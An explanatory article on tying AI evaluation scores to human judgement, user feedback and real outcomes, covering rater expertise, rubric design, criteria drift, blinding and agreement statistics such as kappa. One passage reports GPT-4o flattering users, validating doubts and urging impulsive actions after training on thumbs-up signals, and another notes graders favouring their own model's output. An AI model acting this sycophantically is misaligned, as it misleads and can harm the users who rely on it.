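# Tying AI evaluation scores to the real world with user feedback and expert judgement

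## What an AI score can be tied to

Developers and buyers compare AI systems mostly by automated scores. A computer runs a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and reports how many the model got right. The method is cheap and anyone can repeat it, so people rely on the scores well outside research. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists release announcements, procurement guidelines and public policy debates among the places where they appear. But if a model scores 60% on a test, we can't tell from the score alone what it will do 60% of the time in use.

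If an AI system scores 60% on a test, the literal meaning is that it will give an acceptable answer to 60% of similar questions, where the marking rule decides what counts as acceptable. The score alone doesn't measure how well the system will answer the questions that nurses, programmers or students bring to it. Finding that out requires *anchoring*, which means measuring how an automated score relates to human judgements or real outcomes.

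### Scores, labels and the thermometer

An automated metric is any score that a computer produces without a person judging each output. The most common kind compares the model's answer with a stored one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some tasks. Programming benchmarks usually run the model's code against a test suite instead. For translations and summaries, where many answers are acceptable, researchers have long used metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Learned metrics such as COMET use a trained model to estimate quality. More recently, many evaluators have turned to the LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare the outputs of AI systems.

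People want to know about a *construct*, a quality such as helpfulness or medical safety that cannot be measured directly. In Bean and colleagues' example, the benchmark GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Someone has to argue or show that matching the right answer reflects multi-step reasoning. Often, nobody names the construct. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 50 papers on text generation and found that only 21–36% of the mentions of a metric came with a statement of the quality it measured.

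Evaluators usually check a metric against *human labels*, which are a person's judgements of each output. Thermometers show how this kind of comparison can give a number meaning. Weidinger and colleagues recount that early thermometers gave different readings, which showed how much they depended on a reliable liquid inside them. Attempts to calibrate them then taught people about temperature itself. The Celsius scale is tied to changes of phase, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and the Fahrenheit scale to the human body. A reading of 37°C means something today because people have recorded what water does at that temperature and what it implies about a patient, whereas a score of 60 on most benchmarks has no such record behind it.

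A thermometer that reads 20 degrees one minute and 26 the next in the same bath lacks *reliability*, the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. If it reads 26 every time but the bath is at 20, it is reliable but lacks *criterion validity*, the degree to which a score tracks or predicts an independent measure of what one cares about.

Human judgements are imperfect too. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which assessors judged two near-identical documents for the same search and gave both the same label only 76–85% of the time. If there were two possible labels and the errors were random, 8–14% of the labels would be wrong, so even a perfect metric would match only 86–92% of them.

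Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers tend to infer that ratings are valid because they are reliable, which doesn't follow. It cites evidence that both human raters and LLM judges favor answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. If a judge and a panel of raters share that bias, their agreement is not evidence of correctness. Thomas and colleagues describe the same problem in web search, where a metric may agree with users' clicks only because both depend on key words in a page's title.

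### From a vague concept to a number

Producing an AI score takes a series of decisions, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which decision went wrong. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level framework from political science to separate these decisions. A *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word, a *systematized concept* is an explicit definition, *measurement instruments* are the procedures that produce numbers, and the *measurements* are the numbers. Their running example is measuring the amount of an LLM system's output that demeans social groups.

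Systematization turns the vague concept into a definition. Here the evaluators might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then look in social psychology and linguistics for observable signs of demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They would count each sign in an output and add the counts to get its total. A mistake at this stage changes what the score means, and careful work with the data later can't fix it. For example, the list of signs might omit common slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational", which disabled people could point out but an engineer might never think of.

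Operationalization turns the definition into a measuring instrument. The evaluators decide who or what will do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups, paid crowdworkers or a machine classifier), write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and set a rule for adding up the counts. This step can fail because annotators misread the guidelines or a bug drops one of the counts from the sum. It fails less visibly if the evaluators skipped the definition. According to Wallach and colleagues, this happened with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used stereotyping benchmarks, where crowdworkers had to use their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of what a stereotype is, for instance on whether a factually true generalisation counts as one. An LLM judge with a one-line prompt to rate "helpfulness" is in much the same position.

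Application means running the instrument on actual outputs, and the risk is choosing the wrong outputs. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) propose that every evaluation should state the amount of some concept in instances from a population. People usually report the amount, such as a score of 60%, but leave out the population. In the paper's example, the makers of a search chatbot want to know how often it stereotypes people in ordinary use, but their sample comes from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers provoke stereotyping in 30% of their conversations, that conversations like theirs make up 1% of real traffic, and that the rate in the remaining traffic is 0.1%. The prevalence in use is then 0.01 × 30% + 0.99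 × 0.1%, or about 0.4%. The red-team figure is about 75 times that, even if every conversation was labelled correctly.

An unrepresentative sample can also make something useful look useless. Thomas and colleagues recall that several teams in the early web track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, concluded that hyperlink data was at best no help in web search. It is extremely helpful, but the test's tasks and relevance criteria did not resemble the way people use the web. An unreleased system has no ordinary use to sample from. Its makers cannot simply replay conversations from an older product, because what users typed depended on what that product answered.

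In the interrogation step, evaluators go back from the measurements to examine everything that produced them. Wallach and colleagues offer several tests. Measurements of demeaning text, for example, should resemble those from another validated instrument for the same concept and differ from measurements of something else, such as text that is hostile but not demeaning. They should also predict things outside the concept's definition. If demeaning text is a known source of user complaints, outputs with high counts should attract more complaints.

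Wallach and colleagues argue that comparing a metric with a labelled dataset, as many evaluators already do, covers only one narrow sense of validity. If the human raters and the LLM judge work from the same faulty definition, close agreement between them shows only that the judge applies that definition consistently. A result also holds only for the context in which it was tested, so evaluators who validated a judge on customer-service chats have to repeat the procedure before using it to grade medical advice.

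### One medical chatbot, five reference points

Suppose an LLM judge has passed 60% of a chatbot's answers to medical questions. A woman writes that her calf has ached since a long flight, which may be a pulled muscle or a blood clot that needs urgent treatment. Five things during and after her conversation could serve as the reference for the judge's score.

A physician can read the exchange and label the answer safe or unsafe. The label covers the medical content, including a missing warning that the woman would have no way to notice. Physicians can also label a batch of test questions before release, with results in days. But a physician sees only the text and cannot tell whether the woman understood the answer or what she forgot to mention. Thomas and colleagues reserve the word "gold" for labels from an assessor who has both expertise in the subject and the actual need behind the question.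 A physician reading a stranger's chat has the expertise but not the need, so the label is "silver", and a crowdworker with neither gives "bronze". In their experience, LLM judges detect spam well but seem poor at evaluating medical text, so it would be hard to justify using one for this chatbot without comparing it with physicians.

The woman's own rating, a thumbs-up or a score out of five, arrives within seconds and comes from the person with the sore leg. It reflects whether the answer was clear, civil and about her problem. It is a weaker measure of correctness than the physician's label, since users can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, which it trained and evaluated partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals. Shortly after launch, users reported that the model flattered them, validated their doubts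 and urged impulsive actions. Thomas and colleagues classify those signals as gold, because real users gave them about real needs, but also as invalid for what OpenAI wanted to measure.

Her later behaviour is harder to sway with flattery. Over the next days she may book an appointment, ask the same question in other words, or never return. A booking suggests that she understood and believed the advice, which neither label can establish. But the logs don't record her reasons. If she never returns, her muscle may have healed, she may be in hospital, or she may have decided to ask somebody else, and a hopeful product team will count all three as success. Some behaviour is also a poor guide to other behaviour. In another case from Thomas and colleagues, Netflix optimised its recommendations for clicks and found that this did not produce the subscriber loyalty it wanted.

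A score can be tied to a professional's decision about whether to use the AI's output. If a clinic has a chatbot draft replies to patients, a nurse sends, edits or discards each draft, usually within minutes or hours. The nurse is responsible for the result and takes into account much that a list of grading criteria would omit, such as the clinic's referral rules or a tone that would alarm an anxious patient. A similar decision in software is whether a maintainer merges a piece of code, which the research organisation METR has studied. These decisions are available only where a practitioner reviews the output, and they depend on the practitioner's attention. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists automation bias among the known problems of clinical decision support, meaning that clinicians may trust a recommendation without checking the evidence behind it. If a tired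 nurse sends every draft, the acceptance rate is 100% even if some of the drafts are bad.

The last option is the outcome itself, such as whether someone found the clot in time and how the leg is a month later. The other four are substitutes for it. Outcomes are slow to measure, and for rare conditions it takes a very large number of users before any effect shows. Her leg also depends on much besides the chatbot, so attributing the result to the advice requires a comparison group, ideally a randomised one. The result can also depend on when the outcome is measured. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite trials in which mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms after two to three weeks, while systematic reviews found only weak and mixed evidence of meaningful benefit at longer follow-up. A developer who tied a score to the early measurement would be tying it to a real improvement in health, but the score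 could still be wrong about how users are doing months later.

A score's meaning depends on the reference point it is tied to. A score of 60% could mean that physicians would call 60% of the answers safe, or that 60% of users would do the right thing next, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. Some constructs require several reference points. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of misinformation. Evaluators can judge factual accuracy from the output alone, but they need user studies to learn whether people believe a false statement, and research on the wider system around the model to learn how it spreads.

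Weidinger and colleagues base their general case mainly on other industries that routinely do this kind of measurement. Drugs go through staged trials and then monitoring. Reports to the US database of adverse events after vaccination revealed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. In road safety, the concept being measured changed as evidence came in. The focus was first on drivers' mistakes, then on the "crashworthiness" of the car, and in Europe the concept later widened to include pedestrians and cyclists. Public agencies with money and legal powers did much of this work.

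Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. A drug has a stated use, whereas developers deliberately leave open what a general chatbot is for. The same input can also produce different outputs, and relations between users and chatbots may change over months. All three make measurement harder and make it riskier to assume that a test score will carry over to real use.

### How seldom anyone checks

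Weidinger and colleagues report that, by December 2023, less than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for interaction between humans and AI, and less than 10% considered the broader context. These figures come from Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024). Their paper, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, covers somewhat over 200 safety evaluations from English-language publications dated January 2018 to 15 December 2023, so the figures don't describe tests of translation, coding or general ability. Even evaluations that involve people don't necessarily tie scores to real-world use. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that safety evaluations with human subjects or several turns of dialogue tend to be red teaming or automated attacks. These assume a malicious user, so they provide little evidence about people who use AI without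 meaning harm.

Later reviews are broader and find more checking, though not much. Bean and colleagues examined 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting. About half (53.4%) had some evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, but this count is generous because it includes benchmarks whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

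Yang and colleagues extend the count to 2025, covering 3,334 conference papers on tasks such as dialogue, translation and summarisation. The share of papers with an LLM judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with any human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. In 2025, only 16% of all papers checked their judge against people, or roughly one in three of those that used a judge. Over the whole period, 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge (37.4%) made this check.

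Cost explains only part of this. Another 179 papers used both an LLM judge and human raters but never reported a comparison. In 76.3% of these, about 137 papers, the judge and the people rated at least one quality in common. The researchers had already paid for the human labels and only needed to compare them with the judge's scores.

Yang and colleagues read a subset of 70 papers by hand. Where researchers had compared AI judges with people, the two agreed moderately well on overall quality, but for fluency and coherence the median correlation was around 0.4 or lower, with wide variation. These results give some reason to make this comparison more often. The figures cover research published at four conferences, and companies may check their judges more or less often in private.

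Counts of this kind measure how often people look, not whether they would find a problem. Mondal and Bhardwaj tried to find out by collecting cases in which a system did well on its benchmark and then disappointed. Their table has 28 entries: nine from education, nine from healthcare, six from software engineering and four from law. They see three recurring failures. The first is that the metric measures the wrong thing. For example, a US healthcare algorithm predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and at equal risk scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The second is that the metric covers too short a time. Students may complete more assignments with an AI tool, for instance, but may not be able to repeat the work without it. The third is that an average hides a group or a setting for which the system works badly.

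A collection like this can prove that systems with good scores sometimes produce poor results, and that this happens in different fields. Evaluators can use it as a list of mechanisms to look for. It cannot show how common the gap is. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they chose the cases, and they do not count the systems whose benchmark scores predicted their usefulness well, so the 28 failures could have come from 40 deployments or from 4,000.

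The entries also vary in kind. Several do not involve generative AI, including the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending and a hospital model for detecting sepsis. One is an inference from older psychology rather than a deployment. People remember better what they have had to retrieve for themselves, so AI summaries plausibly weaken memory. The paper gives the number of cases as 28 in the abstract, 25 in the body and 24 in the table heading. Mondal and Bhardwaj call the gap "systematic, cross-domain, and recurring rather than anecdotal". Their evidence supports "cross-domain" and "recurring", but showing that the gap is "systematic" would require sampling benchmarked systems before knowing how they turned out, and following them all.

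### Tasks with checkable answers

Human raters are not needed to mark an answer when a computer can settle whether it is right. A sum has one result and a program passes its tests or fails them, so a panel of raters would add only expense and noise. Yang and colleagues in effect treat such tasks separately, since they left out of their analysis all tasks whose output can be verified by running it or by exact comparison.

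The answer key may still cover less than the user needs. In automated program repair, one of the cases in Mondal and Bhardwaj's table, models frequently produce patches that pass the available tests but leave the underlying defect in place. Another entry is an experiment with GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, in which about 40% of the programs contained a known type of security weakness, whether or not they passed functional tests. The researchers had picked scenarios prone to such weaknesses and tested a version that is now several years old, so the percentage is not an estimate for current tools. The questions on a test can also be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Even if the marking is exact, a high score is poor evidence of how well a model handles problems with awkward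 numbers.

The remedy for bad automated tests is often better ones, but somebody has to discover what the better tests should contain, and people tend to discover this by using the output. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a developer who compares benchmark results with monitoring after release and learns that the generated code works, but that users frequently misunderstand it and apply it wrongly. Testing whether the code works would not have revealed this problem. Once the developer knows about it, they can add a test of legibility to the benchmark, which makes part of the checking automatic again.

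How much human evidence a checkable task needs therefore depends on who has to act on the answer. If another program uses a sorted list, the automated check may be enough. A chatbot that tells the woman to "consider evaluation for deep vein thrombosis" has named the right condition and would be marked correct in an exam, but whether she sees a doctor that evening depends on whether she understands the phrase.

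## Collecting expert annotations

Physicians' labels can serve as a reference for an automated metric only if other competent physicians would have given similar labels. To collect such labels, evaluators first decide who counts as an expert, then draft a *rubric* (a written list of criteria for grading an output), try it on a few outputs and revise it. They then have several raters label the same outputs without knowing which system wrote them, and measure how often the raters agree.

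### Who counts as an expert

In machine translation, changing the raters changed which system came first. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, went back to the outputs of WMT 2020, an annual translation contest, and mixed in translations by people. Crowdworkers and professional translators rated them on the same scale from 0 to 6. These are four of the ten Chinese-to-English entries:

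| Entry | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Human translation B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| VolcTrans (machine) | 5.04 (5th) | 4.03 (3rd) |
| THUNLP (machine) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

The crowdworkers barely told the entries apart. In English-to-German translation, their average scores for the best and worst entries differed by 0.46 points, while the professionals' differed by 1.84. The professionals rated each segment three times and the crowdworkers only once, so chance may explain some of the differences in how close entries were ranked, but extra ratings alone don't widen a gap between averages. A separate pool of professionals, who marked individual errors instead of giving a score, also ranked every human translation above every machine system. The systems are from 2020, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

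The choice of raters also affects which metrics look good. Freitag and colleagues found that some learned metrics matched the professionals' error-based ranking better than the crowdworkers did. An evaluator who had used the crowdworkers' ratings as the reference would have scored those metrics lower for disagreeing.

Job titles are a rough guide to expertise, so some evaluators screen people individually. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, required at least four years in the occupation, a strong CV, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. It accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write tasks, and the average expert had 14 years of experience.

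Most evaluators work with very few experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies that used LLM judges in healthcare. The median number of human evaluators was two. Thirteen studies had none, the other 36 had a median of three, and only five had 20 or more. An evaluator can measure agreement between two physicians but, if they differ, can't tell which of them is unusual. It is also hard to generalize from two people to physicians as a whole, particularly if both work in the same hospital.

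### Drafting the rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known medical test built on rubrics. According to Li and colleagues, 262 physicians took part. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 physician-written criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion carries positive or negative points, and an LLM grader decides whether an answer meets it. The score is the points earned as a share of the points available.

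For the woman whose calf has ached since a long flight, an invented rubric might give 10 points for telling her to get the leg examined that day and 5 for asking about swelling or breathlessness, and deduct 8 for assuring her that it is a pulled muscle. An answer that tells her to see a doctor that day but doesn't ask about either symptom earns 10 of 15 points, or 67%. If it also assures her that it is a pulled muscle, it earns 2 of 15, or 13%.

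*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sets out rules for physicians who write such criteria. Each criterion must describe only one expected or prohibited behaviour. "Mentions a clot and recommends an ultrasound" would break this rule, because a rater could not correctly mark an answer that does only one of the two. The same medical claim cannot earn points twice. The wording has to match the strength of the evidence, so a criterion that says "suggestive of" is different from one that says "diagnostic of". The project divided the work among 14 clinicians: two defined the scope, seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence and two settled disputes. All the physicians declared any conflicts of interest, including those connected with the models under test, and nobody with a direct conflict took part in the final decision on a criterion.

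Experts tend to write different criteria from lay people or language models. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people who had used such services, and five LLMs. They all wrote criteria for answers to set questions, first from the question alone and then after seeing three answers. On a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. A lay user wanted a list of every ingredient. One LLM's criterion required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars, which gives a rater little to check.

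The lay users cared more about layout and plain language, which the experts often forgot until they saw an answer. The LLMs' criteria mostly restated the question. After reading the answers, the LLMs wrote criteria about what was already there, while the people also wrote criteria about what was wrong or missing. For example, when an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion against both. The groups sometimes contradicted each other. One LLM wrote that the answer should explain the glycemic index, and a dietitian wrote that it should leave the term out. Szymanski and colleagues suggest having experts write criteria before they see any output, and again afterwards if there is money for it. The study had only 20 human participants. Its LLMs were of the GPT-4o generation and were given a deliberately minimal prompt, so current models may well write better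 criteria.

Even physicians' rubrics can miss dangerous mistakes. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model's answers to medical benchmark questions and had another model insert one clinical error into each, such as a wrong dose. They graded both versions with the benchmark's rubric and measured how often the original scored higher, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.5. HealthBench's rubrics scored 0.599. The rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a 2026 successor, barely beat chance. The most common result was a tie.

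Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors and judged about 80% of them serious enough to change a diagnosis or treatment. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which were among the errors that the rubrics caught least often, because nobody writing a rubric can list every number that an answer might get wrong. Question-specific criteria did better than generic ones (0.61 against 0.54), but only when they covered the fact that the error had changed. The errors were artificial, and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of mistakes, so these figures don't measure how often rubrics miss errors in ordinary use. Still, an answer can get a high rubric score and contain a serious error. A physician who grades with the same rubric might notice a hundredfold overdose, but could not record it unless the form has a space for other errors.

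### Criteria drift

People often revise their criteria once they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this *criteria drift*. They observed nine developers using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and picks the automated checks that best match the user's grades. The outputs being evaluated were 100 lists of names that an LLM had extracted from tweets.

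Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them started with the rule that every extracted name must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept a list if most of its names were proper nouns.

Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, since people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. People often leave part of what they want unstated until they see a relevant output. All nine participants had a rule against hashtags, but one meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which matched only one participant's grades. Physicians could similarly agree on the criterion "recommends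 timely care" while one means tonight and another means this week.

Drift can improve a rubric or weaken it. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, the dietitians wrote no criteria on whether an answer was understandable before they saw any answers, and an average of 4.2 each afterwards, which looks like an improvement. But the experts, lay users and LLMs also began to converge on features that the answers happened to have, such as bullet points and an encouraging tone. Relaxing "all" to "most" may likewise correct an unreasonable rule, or it may lower the standard to what the model can manage.

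A pilot gives the team a chance to revise the rubric before full annotation begins. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. It is better to take the examples from several systems, so that the rubric isn't tailored to the output of one. After their pilot, Freitag and colleagues added a category for segments too garbled to identify individual errors. They also tried weighting major errors from 1 to 10 times as heavily as minor ones, and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart.

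After the pilot, evaluators should regrade the earlier outputs with the revised rubric, then freeze it for the main round. Otherwise, early and late labels may measure different things. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which raises measured reliability but makes the labels less accurate. Evaluators can also freeze the analysis plan. *EvidenceAgentBench* has so far used only its author's draft rubrics, but the author has planned a check by physicians, with the sample and analysis fixed before any grading begins. A frozen rubric still needs a version number, because Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever become final, as new models bring new kinds of failure.

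### Blinding and overlapping labels

Raters who know which model wrote an answer may grade it by reputation. Freitag and colleagues removed the systems' names and showed each rater the answers in a different random order. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues showed professionals a task and asked them to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The filenames also left out the models' names.

This did not make the comparisons fully blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues left these traces in because removing them would have altered the work the experts were judging. An easy check is to ask raters at the end to guess which system wrote each item. If they guess much better than chance, the results may partly reflect the raters' opinions of the companies.

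Measuring agreement also requires several raters to grade the same items. Freitag and colleagues had six professionals per language pair and wanted three ratings of each segment, so they rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three. Each rater graded all ten translations of a document, so a strict rater affected every system's score.

If triple labelling is too expensive, a subset labelled by more than one expert is enough to estimate agreement. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark of errors in medical reasoning, two physicians independently annotated the same 1,000 items. The agreement figure uses only their first responses, before any check or correction. Raters who have discussed a case will agree about it more often, so agreement measured after discussion no longer predicts what a fresh physician would say.

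### Cohen's kappa by hand

Suppose two physicians read the same 200 chatbot answers. Each accepts 180 of them, or 90%, and they agree on 170, or 85%. Only one table fits these numbers:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| A rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

An agreement rate of 85% sounds good. But two people who accepted 90% of the answers at random, without reading them, would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters have used:

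kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. These physicians have a low kappa because they agree about the easy cases but hardly at all about which answers are unsafe, which the evaluation was meant to determine. In the table, physician A rejected 20 answers, and physician B accepted 15 of those.

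An LLM judge that accepted every answer would agree with each physician 90% of the time, more often than the physicians agree with each other. Its developer could truthfully advertise "90% agreement with experts, above the human level", even though the judge's kappa would be 0 and it would never catch an unsafe answer. A claim that a judge agrees with experts therefore means little unless we also know the agreement expected by chance and how often the experts agree with one another.

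A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. If both physicians had accepted half of the answers and still agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Kappas from an easy test and a hard one are therefore not directly comparable. When rejections are rare, kappa also depends heavily on very few cases. If the two physicians had jointly rejected eight answers instead of five, with each physician's total rejections unchanged, kappa would have doubled to 0.33. It is best to publish the whole table of the physicians' joint decisions.

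Medical benchmarks often report macro-F1 instead. For each label, F1 is twice the number of items on which both raters used it, divided by the total number of times they used it. Here F1 is 330/360 = 0.92 for "accept" and 10/40 = 0.25 for "reject", and macro-F1 is their average, 0.58. If both raters accept equally often, macro-F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2, so chance-level agreement gives 0.5 rather than 0. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, reports a macro-F1 of 0.756 and a kappa of 0.512 between two physicians on 911 items, as the formula predicts. A macro-F1 of 0.756 is therefore only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement, not three-quarters of the way.

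### Three large programmes

*HealthBench* compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes the data as 29,511 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion, each labelled by two to five physicians. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample. *MeditronFO* calculates that the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. If GPT-4.1 and the physicians all marked criteria as met at about the same rate, the scores of 0.709 and 0.672 correspond to kappas of roughly 0.42 and 0.34. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with the physicians about as well as they agree with each other, but their agreement with each other is not high.

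The check also covers only 34 "consensus" criteria, which many conversations share. Most of the benchmark's criteria were written for a single conversation, and evidence about the grader on the shared criteria may not apply to them. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, and 85% of the criteria involved were written for a single conversation. Similar agreement figures also do not guarantee similar scores. *MeditronFO* used another grader, Gemma-4-31B, with a macro-F1 of 0.698. This grader scored the same model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI had on the full benchmark, and 11.6 points higher on the hard questions.

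The successors put more work into the rubrics. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) used conversations that physicians had with ChatGPT for Clinicians, and three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric in three phases. It has 525 cases, and according to *InclusionMed* (2026), its official judge is GPT-5.4. But Farrow and colleagues note that the new rubrics average about two criteria per question, against 11 in their HealthBench sample, which may be why the new rubrics missed more of the inserted errors. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians make the same 82,500 decisions. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 but ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model had written the answers. An agreement figure measured on one model's answers may therefore not hold for the next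 model.

OpenAI's second programme covered conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult cases. They found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o for severe mental health symptoms (677 responses), 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide (630) and 42% fewer for emotional reliance (507). The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time.

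OpenAI did not publish the share of responses that the clinicians found undesirable, so readers cannot calculate kappa. Agreement of 71–77% gives a kappa of 0.42–0.54 if the clinicians rejected half the responses, but only 0.09–0.28 if they rejected a fifth. OpenAI also did not state in the announcement whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response. The reductions are large enough that some real improvement is likely, but their exact size is uncertain.

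OpenAI also reported automated scores, such as 92% compliance for severe symptoms, up from 27%. That is an 89% drop in non-compliant responses, whereas the clinicians found a 39% drop. The automated test compared the update with an earlier GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, so the clinicians' ratings neither contradict nor confirm the automated result. To tie the automated score to expert judgement, OpenAI would have to publish both kinds of rating for the same responses.

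GDPval has professionals compare models' finished work with that of a human expert. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and an average task takes an expert about seven hours. On a public subset of 220 tasks, each comparison took over an hour, and the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues then built an automated grader from GPT-5. They scored each comparison as 1 if the model's work won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost, and measured agreement as 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Agreement was 70.8% between two human experts and 65.7% between the automated grader and the experts. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to give their own output higher scores. The researchers offer the grader as a cheap substitute but still recommend human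 experts.

They did not report kappa, reasoning that a win, a tie and a loss form an ordered scale, but some chance-corrected measures work for ordered scales. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used one, Krippendorff's alpha, for physicians' three-way labels. Chance matters in their study because agreement was highest for the weakest models. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who each picked it at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time, so some of the agreement may come from graders expecting the weak model to lose.

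In later work based on GDPval, LLMs often make the comparisons. *WorkFactory* (2026) rates models with GDPval-AA, in which an LLM compares two anonymous pieces of work and is told not to guess who made them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge and found that it agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Patwardhan and colleagues used the professionals' judgements from 2025 to test one grader, so every new judge needs its own comparison with people.

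### Whether to settle disagreements

When several experts label the same items, some labels will conflict. These conflicts are usually resolved by majority vote or by adjudication, in which a senior expert or a panel decides. This catches mistakes made by tired raters and gives each item the single right answer that most ways of scoring a judge need. However, the final labels look more certain than the raters were. In *JHealthBench-L*, the two physicians' macro-F1 against each other was 0.756, while the adjudicated labels scored 0.858 against one and 0.898 against the other.

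*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) objects that sometimes more than one label is reasonable. Evaluators normally make raters pick a single option, which the paper calls forced choice. Raters could instead tick every option they find reasonable, which gives a *response set*. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the sore calf to see a doctor "in the next day or two". Two physicians may both think that "safe" and "unsafe" are defensible, because it depends on whether her leg is swollen, which she didn't mention. If forced to choose, one may tick "safe" and the other "unsafe", so the records show a disagreement even though the physicians hold the same view. An LLM judge that picks "unsafe" is then marked right or wrong depending on which physician's label is used as the reference.

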